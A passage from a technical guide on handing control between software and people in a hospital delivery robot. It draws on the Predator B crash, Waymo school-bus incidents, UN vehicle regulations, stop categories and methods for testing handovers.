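HELP's deletion of unfinished batches matters even more for a robot on wheels. If an undeleted batch covers one second of driving, the hospital robot could travel another 1.2 m on the software's old plan after the nurse has taken over. The arbiter should also discard joystick messages sent before the grant. The nurse may have pushed the stick several times before it had any effect, and the robot should not carry out those pushes afterwards.

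Deleting a queue can remove a command that the robot needed. If the second half of the batch contained the braking for a corner, the wheels may keep their last speed. The arbiter therefore has to replace the deleted commands. Controlled braking is a suitable default if no valid command arrives within, say, a tenth of a second.

### Starting from the current command

Suppose the software is driving at 0.5 m/s and the nurse's first command is 0.8 m/s. If the arbiter passes her command straight to the wheels, the target speed jumps by 0.3 m/s in one control cycle, and the motors jolt the vials. To avoid this, the arbiter can start from the software's last command and let the difference fade over a time T:

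command = n + (s − n₀) × (1 − t/T).

Here n is the nurse's present command, n₀ is her first command, s is the software's last command and t is the time since the switch. With T = 1 second, the target rises from 0.5 m/s to 0.65 m/s after half a second and 0.8 m/s after one second, a gentle acceleration of 0.3 m/s².

The formula is dangerous if she commands a stop during the fade. If she does so after 0.2 seconds, n is zero and the rest of the formula gives −0.3 × 0.8 = −0.24 m/s, so the robot would drive backwards. If the software had been commanding a higher speed than she was, the robot would keep rolling forwards. A stop command must therefore cancel the fade immediately.

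The new controller's internal values need matching too. On a 1-in-20 ramp, the motors have to keep pushing to stop the base from rolling back. If a new controller starts with zero force and takes half a second to build up enough, the base rolls about 6 cm. The new controller should start with the force the motors are already applying. However, if the old controller lost its authority because it was giving dangerous commands, copying them would preserve the fault, and the robot should stop first.

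Control of an actuator with only two states, such as a valve or a parking brake, cannot pass gradually from one commander to the next. The actuator should keep its current state until the new commander deliberately changes it. *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an accident in which an actuator changed state without such a deliberate command.

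In April 2006, a pilot on the ground was flying a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft, over Arizona for US Customs and Border Protection. The control station had two nearly identical consoles. On the pilot's console, one lever opened the engine's fuel valve in its forward position and closed it in the middle position. On the other console, the matching lever normally adjusted the camera and was usually in the middle. When the pilot's console froze, he switched control to the other one without first moving its lever forward, so the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

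He noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display showed no engine data, and the station used a single tone for every fault. The aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house but injured no one. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly.

A checklist already required pilots to match the levers before switching control. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, it also required a pilot at each console, and the pilot said he had skipped the matching because he was in a "hurry". People hand over control in a hurry whenever something has just failed, so they are most likely to skip checklist steps when those steps matter most. A very similar Coast Guard aircraft had lost its engine in the same way in 2004, although its crew restarted the engine.

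A change proposed after the crash would block the transfer while the two consoles' levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not yet judge whether it worked, because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details. Such a block could also leave control stuck at a frozen console if the system cannot read that console's levers. Comparing the position of the new console's lever with the actual position of the fuel valve would be safer.

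### Deliberate takeovers and accidental touches

The nurse's sleeve may catch the joystick, or a patient may lean on it. To avoid mistaking this for a takeover, the arbiter could require both a closed grip switch and a movement of more than 15 percent of the stick's range for 0.2 seconds, which a sleeve will rarely cause together. Because of the 0.2-second delay, the robot travels another 24 cm at full speed before it responds to a real takeover.

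The stop button should work without any such delay, since a missed stop can injure somebody and an unnecessary one usually delays the robot by only a few seconds. If a touch on the joystick is unclear, the robot can slow down and display "Grip the handle to steer" rather than ignore the touch or hand over control. This helps a nurse who is trying to take over and does little harm if nobody is.

If the threshold is too high, a person who should be able to take control may be unable to. Draft United Nations rules for automatic steering in cars required designers to suppress excessive steering force so that drivers could still steer. In its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016), OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, asked for objective thresholds to ensure that a driver could safely override the system. For the hospital robot, the designer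 should test the grip and the stick with the staff who have the smallest and weakest hands, with and without gloves.

Taking control and giving it back should also require different actions. In the conversation experiment by Kawai and colleagues, the same microphone button did both. An operator who is unsure whether the first click worked may click again and return control by mistake. That would cause an awkward pause in a conversation, but on a robot it could set the wheels moving.

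### The first seconds after the switch

The base travels 5.4 m at 1.2 m/s in the 4.5 seconds the nurse needs to reach stable control. The monitor should therefore stay active during and after the switch, as emergency braking should in a car. The arbiter could also limit the speed to 0.5 m/s during that time, which reduces the distance to 2.25 m.

As with blending, the monitor has to check the command that reaches the wheels, after any fading. A change of commander must not clear a stop that the monitor has already ordered, or faulty software could clear the stop by handing over control and taking it back.

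### An answer that was wrong

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of how a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin, Texas.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an assistant in Michigan replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

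The car had acted correctly on its own until it received the answer. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* stresses that its cars can reject such advice, but that ability gives little protection when a car asks because it cannot settle the question itself. The NTSB's account does not explain why the assistant answered "No", and investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

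This error differs from an earlier fault in Waymo's software. According to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of August 2025 caused some cars to treat themselves as blocking a school bus and drive on to get out of its way, although its signals were still active. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. The Austin car sent its question eight weeks later, and the software update could not prevent a person from giving the wrong answer.

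CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four violations in Austin after the update. Waymo replied that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's filing as saying that "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. The query, which is not a finding against Waymo, will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

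### Which answers the robot should check or refuse

In Austin, answering "No" to a factual question let the car proceed, so the answer worked as an approval. A hospital robot could instead offer the answers "wet", "dry" and "cannot tell", and wait unless the assistant chooses "dry". It should also show the consequence next to that choice, as in "Dry: the robot will drive across."

How far the robot should trust an answer depends on what it believed beforehand. Let p be the robot's estimate that a dark patch is water, m the share of puddles that assistants mistake for dry floor, and c the share of dry patches that they recognise. After the answer "dry", the probability of water is

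p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × c).

Suppose assistants are right 98 percent of the time in both cases, so m = 0.02 and c = 0.98. If the robot thought water was 20 percent likely, an answer of "dry" reduces this to 0.5 percent. If it thought water was 80 percent likely, the risk is still 7.5 percent. In the second case, the robot should take another picture, ask a second person or choose another route. A second independent "dry" would reduce the risk to about 0.2 percent. But two people looking at the same blurred picture will probably make the same mistake, so a new picture from another angle is more useful than a second opinion on the old one.

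The robot can accept an answer that makes it more cautious, such as "wait", as long as waiting is safe where it stands. It should check answers that let it move, and some it should refuse:

- **A path through something solid.** If the laser scanner measures an object at knee height, an assistant who sees only a shadow on the video cannot overrule it.
- **An answer about an old scene.** Each answer should refer to a particular picture and place, so that the robot can ask again if the scene has changed.
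- **An instruction beyond the assistant's authority.** Opening the gripper and switching off the monitor are examples.

A car could apply a similar check at a school bus by waiting until its own cameras show the stop arms folded, whatever the remote assistant says. If the arms are hidden from the cameras, the car may wait too long, and a second assistant could then look at a live picture. Remote assistance would be useless if the car rejected too many correct answers, so the designer should let it reject them only when a mistake could injure somebody.

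### Returning control to the robot

Once the robot is past the hose, the nurse presses a button marked "Robot drives". The handover sequence then runs in reverse, with the readiness check applied to the software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires that the original problem is solved and that somebody renews the robot's authority before it resumes. The software should also have located the robot on the map and have a clear path for the next 10 m or so. Without that last check, a second hose 3 m further on would make the robot call the nurse back after 2.5 seconds.

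If the software fails the check, the robot should say why and leave the nurse in control of the wheels. She can drive it further or park it beside the wall. The software also has to plan a new path from where she has left the robot, because the old one may lead back to the hose. The base can stand still during the switch, sound a short tone and wait two seconds to give her time to step away. A car on a motorway can't stand still during the switch, so its driver has to keep steering until the car confirms that it has taken over.

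### The record of each transfer

The Predator investigators could confirm the position of the fuel lever because the system had recorded it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends logs with software versions, hardware configuration, proposed and executed actions, and synchronised times. For the hospital robot, each transfer should leave:

- the request as the person saw it, including the picture
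- the time of each of the seven steps
- the old commander's last command and the new one's first
- any answer, and whether the robot followed or refused it
- the monitor's interventions during the next ten seconds

The robot should keep the same record when a transfer fails or somebody abandons it halfway. If a nurse grips the joystick, waits and walks away, the handover did not work, and the record should show this even though control never transferred. Since the pictures may show patients, the hospital should limit who can see them and delete them once nobody needs them for an investigation.

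## What the robot should do when nobody answers

A hospital robot will eventually request help at night when nobody is there to answer. It can always brake in front of the obstacle, but if it stands there for hours, it may block a bed or let the blood samples it is carrying spoil. The designer has to plan what else the robot may try before it resorts to stopping, and for how long.

### Six choices and a test for moving on

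The choices below start with the one that disturbs the robot's work least.

| Choice | On the hospital robot | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request more strongly | Louder tone, flashing light, "Stopping in 3 seconds" | The repeat has had time to work and nobody has reacted |
| Slow down | 0.5 m/s instead of 1.2 m/s | The extra seconds have run out, or the slow robot is in people's way |
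| Ask someone else | Remote assistant, then the next ward | Nobody on the list can answer in the time left |
| Continue with a reduced task | Longer route, or delivery to a nearer refrigerator | The reduced task needs the missing answer too |
| Stop in a better place | Alcove beside the corridor | The way there is not clear, or the robot may fail before it arrives |
| Stop here | Brake, keep hold of the tray | – |

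The robot may try the choice in any row only if it would still have time to stop safely if that choice failed. Otherwise, it skips that choice. A robot with a failing wheel, for example, has too little time for the earlier choices and goes straight to the last row.

The robot may also have to decide on its best option first. Suppose the hose lies 30 m ahead and there is an alcove after 15 m. By the monitor's cautious figures, the robot has to brake for the hose after 24 seconds, but for the alcove after only 11.5. It must then either turn in or risk stopping in the corridor. Given the ward's daytime response times (half within 8 seconds, 95 percent within 25), about four out of five nurses who have not answered by then will still answer within the 24 seconds. Driving on is a reasonable risk in a wide corridor, but not if the robot could end up blocking a fire door.

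When the robot asks someone else for help, it usually has to ask a different question. The remote assistant cannot steer, so the robot has to ask what the object is instead of asking for a driver. In the puddle example, the assistant took 97 seconds to answer, but the robot had to brake in 24. If the robot is likely to need the assistant, it should therefore send the assistant its question at the start, along with the request for a driver.

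A reduced task has the advantage of needing no human help. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions may lower costs, but withholding help that a robot needs can make it less safe or stop it from finishing its task. The robot may take a detour if it could have done so without asking, but it should not squeeze past the hose just because nobody objected.

### How long to wait

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe studied this problem in office software in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Each member of their research group had a software assistant that could, for example, reschedule meetings, and it had to decide what to do when its user did not reply. An early version cancelled a weekly research meeting by mistake because the time limit for an answer had passed. Another assistant postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

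Their remedy was to plan the whole sequence in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. It sets out who gets the decision first, how long they have, who gets it next, and when the software should act to gain more time.

A simplified version of their model gives a rule for how long to wait. Let r be the rate at which answers arrive, H the value of the person's decision, R the value of what the robot would do by itself, and c(t) the cost of each further second of delay after t seconds. During a very short time dt, the chance of an answer is r × dt, and an answer gains H − R. The same moment of waiting costs c(t) × dt. The robot should therefore wait as long as

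r × (H − R) > c(t).

Suppose a nurse answers at a rate of 0.05 per second, or after 20 seconds on average. Her decision is worth 10 points and the robot's own choice is worth 6, so waiting gains an expected 0.05 × (10 − 6) = 0.2 points per second. Delay loses 0.01t points per second, where t is the number of seconds the robot has waited. This loss reaches 0.2 points per second after 20 seconds, at which point the robot should stop waiting and act.

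| Longest wait | Requests answered in that time | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0% | 6.00 |
| 10 s | 39% | 7.21 |
| 20 s | 63% | 7.47 |
| 40 s | 86% | 7.08 |
| 60 s | 95% | 6.60 |
| No limit | 100% | 6.00 |

With these numbers, a robot that waits without limit does no better on average than one that never asks. However, the average result hardly changes near the best time limit. A 10-second limit scores only about a quarter of a point below the best, so a designer with only rough estimates of the values can still choose a decent limit.

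The assumption that matters more is the constant answer rate. If the nurse is in the corridor, 20 seconds of silence may just mean that her hands are full. But perhaps nobody is there. Suppose the corridor is empty half the time, and the robot cannot tell. Every silent second makes an empty corridor more likely, and the effective answer rate falls to

0.05 / (1 + e^(0.05t)).

The robot should now stop waiting for an answer after about 8 seconds instead of 20. By then the chance that anyone is within earshot has dropped to 40 percent. Waiting 20 seconds can still be justified if a nurse presses the flashing button or a camera detects a person, but the robot has to brake by the same deadline either way.

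The robot can also reduce the penalty for waiting. Suppose it loses half a point by pulling into the alcove at once, but the delay penalty is then only 0.002t per second. If nurses answer just as quickly there, the rule allows a wait of 100 seconds and the average result rises to about 8.7, even after subtracting the half point. Scerri and colleagues built this kind of time-buying action into their strategies. The meeting that was moved 50 times shows that such actions need their own limit.

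Like the earlier comparison of costs, the waiting rule can only be used to choose between safe options. If the robot has to brake after 5 seconds, it does, and the rule then sets how long it stays stopped before trying something else.

### What the road rules require

Cars are the robots with the most detailed rules on unanswered requests. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The driver may do something else while the system drives. In the March 2023 version, the system must send a handover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation) as soon as it detects an unplanned event that it cannot handle. The request must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Within 4 seconds, it must become stronger and, if the car is moving, include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel.

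The car keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a stop. The manoeuvre may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the request, or at once if the car or the system has a severe failure. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on, and aim for the safest stopping place it can reach. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

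For an event that the car knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching that point if nobody answers. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m in the 10 seconds after the request and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². It must therefore ask at least 524 m ahead, unless it slows down earlier.

The driver can take over at any stage. Braking harder than the car does overrides its speed control, and steering with enough force for long enough overrides its steering. Once a takeover request or a stopping manoeuvre is under way, the driver can also take over just by taking hold of the wheel, if the car detects that the driver is attentive. However, the car may weaken or ignore an input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay the handover until an emergency manoeuvre is over.

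Regulation No. 157 also deals with drivers who are no longer available. The car must look for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it sends the takeover request. A driver who loses consciousness could go unnoticed for 30 seconds, then receive warnings for 15 and a request for 10. At 130 km/h, the car covers 2 km in those 55 seconds, before it begins the stopping manoeuvre. This delay is tolerable only because the system is supposed to drive safely without the driver during that time.

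*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers level 2 assistance, where that assumption does not hold, and it treats the waiting time in the opposite way.

| | Regulation No. 157 | Regulation No. 171, original text |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to watch the road | The system | The driver |
| First signal | On detecting an unplanned event or failure | After at most 5 s of looking away |
| Stronger signal | At most 4 s later | At most 3 s later |
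| Start of the stopping manoeuvre | **No earlier** than 10 s after the request | **No later** than 10 s after the first stronger signal |
| Afterwards | System unavailable until the next engine start | Same, if it has happened more than once |

The level 2 car starts its stop within 5 + 3 + 10 = 18 seconds if the driver looks away and doesn't look back. If the driver only takes their hands off the wheel, the limits add up to 25 seconds, or 30 if the car can confirm that the driver is still watching the road.

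The hospital robot needs a minimum wait, to give the person a chance to answer, and a maximum wait, to protect everyone else from a machine that cannot manage alone. If its navigation software works and only the hose is in the way, it should give people a fair number of seconds before it turns round. If it has lost track of where it is, the maximum wait should be short.

### The new regulation on automated driving

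Neither regulation covers a car without a driver. In June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted draft Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to enter into force in roughly a month, but on 30 July the United Nations (2026) formally notified the participating countries and gave them six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth object, so its status stays open until the end of January 2027. Even if it is adopted, each country must still grant its own approvals before driverless cars can use its roads, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains.

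The draft relies less on fixed tests than its predecessors did. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that it relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and monitoring after the sale. The draft calls the state the fallback aims for a "mitigated risk condition".

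The experts had already begun to discuss changes before the objection period ended. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises proposals from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. They would require stronger warnings if the user does not re-engage as expected. If the available time runs out, the system would have to end the transfer, carry out its fallback and promptly tell the user why. Another proposal would require the fallback whenever there is too little time for a safe transfer from the start, which suggests that the countries behind the proposals do not find the draft explicit enough.

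The United Kingdom raised the case closest to the hospital robot's. It suggested that the experts might develop requirements for what a system does if it expects remote support and gets none. For now, a designer will find more material on unresponsive drivers than on unresponsive control rooms.

China published a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 cars, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. Like Regulation No. 157, it requires a level 3 system to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027.

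### When stopping causes harm

All these rules end with a vehicle at rest, which is a poor outcome for a machine that needs power to stay upright. If a walking robot's motors lose power with its body half a metre above the floor, the body can hit the ground in about a third of a second, too fast for anyone beside it to step away. Such a robot has to sit or kneel before its motors shut off, as Spot does in its gentler emergency stop.

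The stop categories of IEC 60204-1 are a good way to plan what each actuator should do when nobody answers. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 cuts it after a controlled stop, and category 2 leaves it on. Makers of motor electronics sell matching functions called "safe torque off", "safe stop 1" and "safe stop 2". Safe stop 2 has to keep checking that the motor is standing still, since a powered motor can start moving again.

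| Actuator | Category | What happens | Why not another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive motors | 1 | The base brakes, then loses drive power | Category 0 gives up controlled braking |
| Parking brake | 1, together with the motors | A spring closes it once the wheels are still | Category 0 would close it at full speed |
| Arm joints | 1 | The arm stops, and spring-loaded brakes lock the joints | Category 0 stops it less smoothly, and category 2 drains the battery |
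| Gripper | 2 | The fingers stop moving but keep squeezing | Categories 0 and 1 would drop the vials |

If a spring closes the parking brake and an electric current holds it open, the brake still works when the battery fails, but it also snaps shut while the base is moving at 1.2 m/s. A small energy store can prevent this. If the brake's coil draws 10 W and the base needs up to 2 seconds to stop, holding the brake open takes at most 20 joules, which a thumb-sized capacitor can store. The motor electronics also need a reserve so that the base can brake during those 2 seconds.

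Emergency stops normally have to be category 0 or 1, so the designer has to justify an exception for the gripper. A gripper that locks mechanically would not need an exception, because it holds the tray without power and could use category 0. With either gripper, the nurse needs the release lever, and the arm needs a similar one in case its locked joints trap somebody against a bed.

A category 2 stop can last only as long as the robot has power. Suppose the gripper draws 6 W while it holds the tray, the computer and radio draw 24 W, and the robot keeps 60 watt-hours in reserve. It can then wait for two hours. If nobody has answered after, say, 20 minutes, the arm should lower the tray into a rack on the base, provided that the arm still appears reliable to the software. After that, the robot can lose all power without breaking anything. The safest response to an unanswered request is therefore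 to stop quickly, then move to a state that needs no power while the robot still has the energy to do so.

### Cars that police and firefighters had to move

A parked robot can endanger people elsewhere even if it is safe where it stands. In August 2025, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in Redwood City, California, reached traffic slowed by a fire and could not get past, even with help from a remote assistant. A California Highway Patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. Blasting News (2026) reports at least six cases within a few months in which police or firefighters had to drive or remove a stuck Waymo car, some at crime scenes.

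At a hearing in San Francisco on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that emergency crews were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. Waymo has a roadside team and uses local towing companies, but declined to say how often they go out. It told the hearing that it had trained more than 30,000 emergency responders worldwide to deal with its cars. Training helps an officer move a car quickly, but moving it still interrupts the call the officer was on.

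*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation with similar findings. San Francisco officials said that police officers frequently had to help with stalled robotaxis. City leaders in Austin said that Waymo cars had obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. Waymo replied that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may well be true, but a rate per ride is the wrong measure for this hazard, because a car that stops in an empty street at night and one that stops in front of an ambulance each count as one incident.

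Unanswered prompts also led to some of the police calls. When passengers did not get out at the end of a ride, Waymo's staff sometimes asked responders to check on them, and the responders found drunk people asleep on the back seat. Remote staff find it hard to tell sleep from a medical emergency. According to Maxwell, Waymo says it has since cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

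The draft UN rules may not capture these cases well. In April 2026 SAE International pointed out that the text does not require a manufacturer to report a stop in an unsafe place as long as the vehicle reached its mitigated risk condition (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A car that stops across the entrance of a fire station could then count as a success. SAE International separately proposed that the official guidance make clear that a system leaving its operating conditions must aim for a safe place that also complies with traffic rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

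The hospital can decide in advance where its robot must never wait, such as lift doorways, fire doors and the corridor to intensive care. The robot should enter these places only if it can get through without asking anyone. It may still break down unexpectedly, so any passer-by must be able to push it aside.

Suppose the robot weighs 80 kg. With its wheels free, a push of about 16 newtons keeps it rolling, roughly the force needed to lift a large bottle of water. With the parking brake on and rubber tyres, moving it may take 400 newtons, which a nurse on a polished floor will not manage. The robot therefore needs a handle that releases the brake without software, with a label that somebody can understand in two seconds. The brake should close again when the person lets go, because on a 1-in-20 ramp gravity pulls the robot downhill with about 39 newtons.

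### Aircraft that lose their pilot

A drone that has lost its radio link cannot ask its operator what to do, so the operator chooses a lost-link procedure before take-off. A small drone typically hovers for a few seconds in case the link returns, climbs above the surrounding trees and buildings, flies back to its starting point and lands. Other common procedures are landing on the spot and continuing the planned route. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, so it usually circles instead.

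The main advantage of such a procedure is that other people can know it beforehand. Air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft away from a large drone's planned route, and in the United States the drone can transmit the code 7400 to tell them it has lost its link. The hospital robot could likewise have a few marked waiting places. If everyone on the ward knows that a robot without a connection goes to the bay beside the linen room, nobody has to guess where it is heading or search for the samples.

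A lost-link procedure assumes that the rest of the machine works. After the engine of the Predator B stopped over Arizona in 2006, the pilot deliberately switched off the ground transmitter. He expected the aircraft to begin its lost-link procedure, climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until he could reconnect. Without engine power, it could only descend. Before starting a fallback, a robot should check that the systems the fallback needs are working. The hospital robot also needs a second plan for faults that both cut off communication and stop it from driving.

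Garmin Autoland can land a small aircraft when the pilot stops responding. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems unresponsive. The pilot can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot. Autoland picks an airport based on runway length, weather, terrain and fuel, announces its plans over the radio, lands, brakes and shuts the engines down. The design puts landing everyone safely ahead of keeping the runway open, so other aircraft cannot land there until somebody tows the stopped aircraft away.

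On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots on board landed this way at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, reportedly the system's first completed landing in a real emergency. The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said neither pilot was incapacitated, although the automatic radio messages and early reports had said one was. According to the company, cabin pressure dropped suddenly, the pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the system switched itself on because of the low pressure. The pilots did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and there were clouds, ice and mountains around them, so they chose to leave the system on and watch it, ready to take over if it went wrong.

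If the operator's account is right, Autoland wrongly treated two busy pilots as absent. This did no harm because they could still have overruled it, but it misled everyone on the radio. A robot should therefore report only what it has measured, such as "No answer for 30 seconds", because a guess such as "Nurse unavailable" may send a colleague running. The pilots' choice also suggests that people who say nothing may be content with what the machine is doing. A button marked "Carry on without me" would let the nurse say so and end the robot's wait.

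### Answers that come too late

Suppose the remote assistant answers "Safe to drive over" when the robot has already given up on crossing the hose and is on its way to the alcove. The answer would have been useful ten seconds earlier. If the robot obeys it now, it may turn round in front of a person who has just watched it pull aside.

Every request should carry a number and expire as soon as its time runs out, the scene changes, or the robot commits to another choice. The arbiter then refuses any permission that carries the old number. The assistant should immediately see that the request has expired, in a message such as "Expired: robot is moving to the alcove". Otherwise they will believe they have solved the problem and open the next case.

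How long an answer stays valid depends on how quickly the situation it describes can change. The robot's scanner detects people and trolleys, so the time limit only has to cover what the scanner cannot judge. If cleaners might mop the corridor at any time, an answer that the floor is dry should expire after a minute or two. An answer that the left lift is out of order can remain valid until somebody reports a repair.

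Only permissions should expire. The robot should still act on a late "stop" or "there is somebody behind you", because it loses little by doing so if the warning is out of date. However, if it is somewhere it must not wait, such as a doorway, it should finish moving clear before it stops.

Regulation No. 157 allows a later response, since a driver may take over during the stopping manoeuvre. The difference is that the driver sees the road as it is now, while the assistant's answer is about an earlier picture. A nurse who grips the joystick during the drive to the alcove also sees the current situation, so the robot should let her take over after the same readiness check as before.

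If the robot asks several people, two of them may answer. If the nurse has pressed "Wait" and the assistant then approves a path, the robot should keep waiting and show each of them the other's answer. If both give permission and their answers differ only in the route, the robot should follow the first valid one. It should also withdraw a request it no longer needs, so that the nurse doesn't make an unnecessary trip.

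### Who may start it again

A car that has stopped under Regulation No. 157 may not move off without manual input, and the driver can switch the automation on again only after restarting the engine. This is sensible when the driver has just failed to respond and may be ill. If the hospital applied the same rule to every unanswered request, a robot that met a closed door at 3 a.m. would stand there until the morning shift, even if a porter opened the door five minutes later. It makes more sense for the restart rule to depend on why the robot stopped.

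| Why the robot is waiting | What has to be true first | Who may let it go |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle, now gone | Monitor's return condition holds, path is clear | The software |
| The software could not interpret the scene | A new request with a new picture has an answer | Remote assistant or nurse |
| Lost connection | Link steady for 10 seconds, old commands deleted | The software, if it needs no help |
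| Somebody pressed the stop button | That person, or another at the robot, has looked around it | A person at the robot |
| A second unanswered request at the same place that night | Somebody has found out why | The fleet's supervisor |

The robot should give the same tone and two-second pause as when it takes over from a nurse, no matter who allows it to move. Releasing the stop button, like resetting the monitor, should permit movement but not start it. Otherwise, the base would start rolling if a nurse released the button to see whether it was stuck.

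The last row in the table is adapted from Regulation No. 171, which requires the assistance to be disabled for the rest of the trip after the driver repeatedly fails to respond. In the car, the driver is most likely at fault, but in the hospital the problem is more likely to be the plan. Perhaps the night nurse cannot hear the tone from the medication room, or the duty list still names somebody who left in March. The other robots should avoid that corridor until someone has checked, since their requests for help there would also go unanswered.

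## Testing whether a handover works

Before the robot starts work, the designer should test whether the night nurse can hear its tone from the medication room. The designer should set the pass criteria before testing, because people who have spent a year building a robot tend to accept almost any result.

### What to measure

Successful deliveries are a poor measure of a handover. As *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out, a completion rate does not separate safe successes from those that a robot achieved by behaving unsafely. A delivery of samples counts as a success even if the nurse scrapes an occupied bed on the way. Six other measures are more useful, although each can mislead.

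| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered in time | Answers within the time budget, divided by all requests | It looks better if unanswered requests drop out of the total |
| Slow responses | 95th and 99th percentiles, counting unanswered requests as the slowest | With 100 requests, the 99th percentile depends on one or two people |
| Safety margin | Free distance minus stopping distance, at the request, at the switch and at its lowest in the next ten seconds | A single reading at the switch misses a margin that keeps shrinking |
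| False requests | Requests that needed no human action, divided by all requests | A robot that never asks scores zero |
| Time stopped | Minutes of waiting per delivery, and the longest single stop | An average hides one hour in a lift doorway |
| Authority errors | Control cycles with two commanders for an actuator, or none where it needs one | The arbiter's record may show one commander while two programs' commands reach the motor |

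Suppose the robot sends 100 requests, and nurses answer 90 in time, 6 too late and 4 never. The share answered in time is 90 percent, but it rises to 94 percent if the designer leaves out the four unanswered requests. The 95th percentile of response time falls among the late answers, and the 97th has no value because it falls among the unanswered requests.

The safety margin needs to be measured several times because Wang and Zhou found that the gap to the car ahead often keeps shrinking after a driver takes over. If the nurse takes control when the base is 2 m from a bed and moving towards it at 0.5 m/s, the base needs 0.26 m to stop, so the margin is 1.74 m. After three more seconds at that speed, the margin is 0.24 m.

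An actuator can sometimes be left without a commander. The arm, for example, has none while the nurse steers, and stays locked. But if the wheels of a moving robot have no commander for even one cycle, a hundredth of a second, that is an error, because the transfer is not working as designed and the next gap may be longer.

### Checking every state and transition

The designer can check the authority logic before the robot moves. Command of the base has three possible states: the software has it, the nurse has it, or nobody has it while the monitor brakes. There are eight stages, which are normal driving and the seven steps of a handover. There are also five yes-or-no conditions: whether the joystick's link works, whether the nurse is gripping the handle, whether the monitor has tripped, whether somebody has pressed the stop button, and whether the base is moving. That makes 3 × 8 × 2⁵ =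 768 combinations. If ten kinds of event can occur in each, there are 7,680 transitions to check.

Nobody will work through these reliably by hand, but a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, can do it quickly. The designer's description should allow each message to get lost, arrive late or arrive twice, and should let the arbiter restart at any moment. The checker then looks for violations of rules such as these:

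- Two parties never command the same actuator.
- A moving base always has a commander, or the monitor is braking it.
- A change of commander never clears a stop or opens the gripper.
- The software regains the wheels only after a person has returned them.
- Every request ends in an answer, a transfer, a withdrawal or the fallback.

For each violation, the checker prints the events that lead to it. The published rule for changing states in *HELP* would fail this check, because a late movement command can end the standby.

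The hospital robot passes if no reachable state breaks a rule. Since the checker examines a description and not the program, the designer should then replay every transition on the real arbiter, with the wheels off the floor, and check that the results match.

### Injecting faults

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that components that passed their own checks can still form an unsafe robot if their assumptions conflict. For example, the joystick may send ten messages a second while the arbiter brakes after a tenth of a second without one. The base would then stutter whenever a message was slightly late. Testers find such conflicts by running the whole robot and causing failures on purpose.

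| Fault | How to cause it | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Disconnect the joystick while a tester drives at 1.2 m/s | The base stops within 1.26 m, and the software does not take over |
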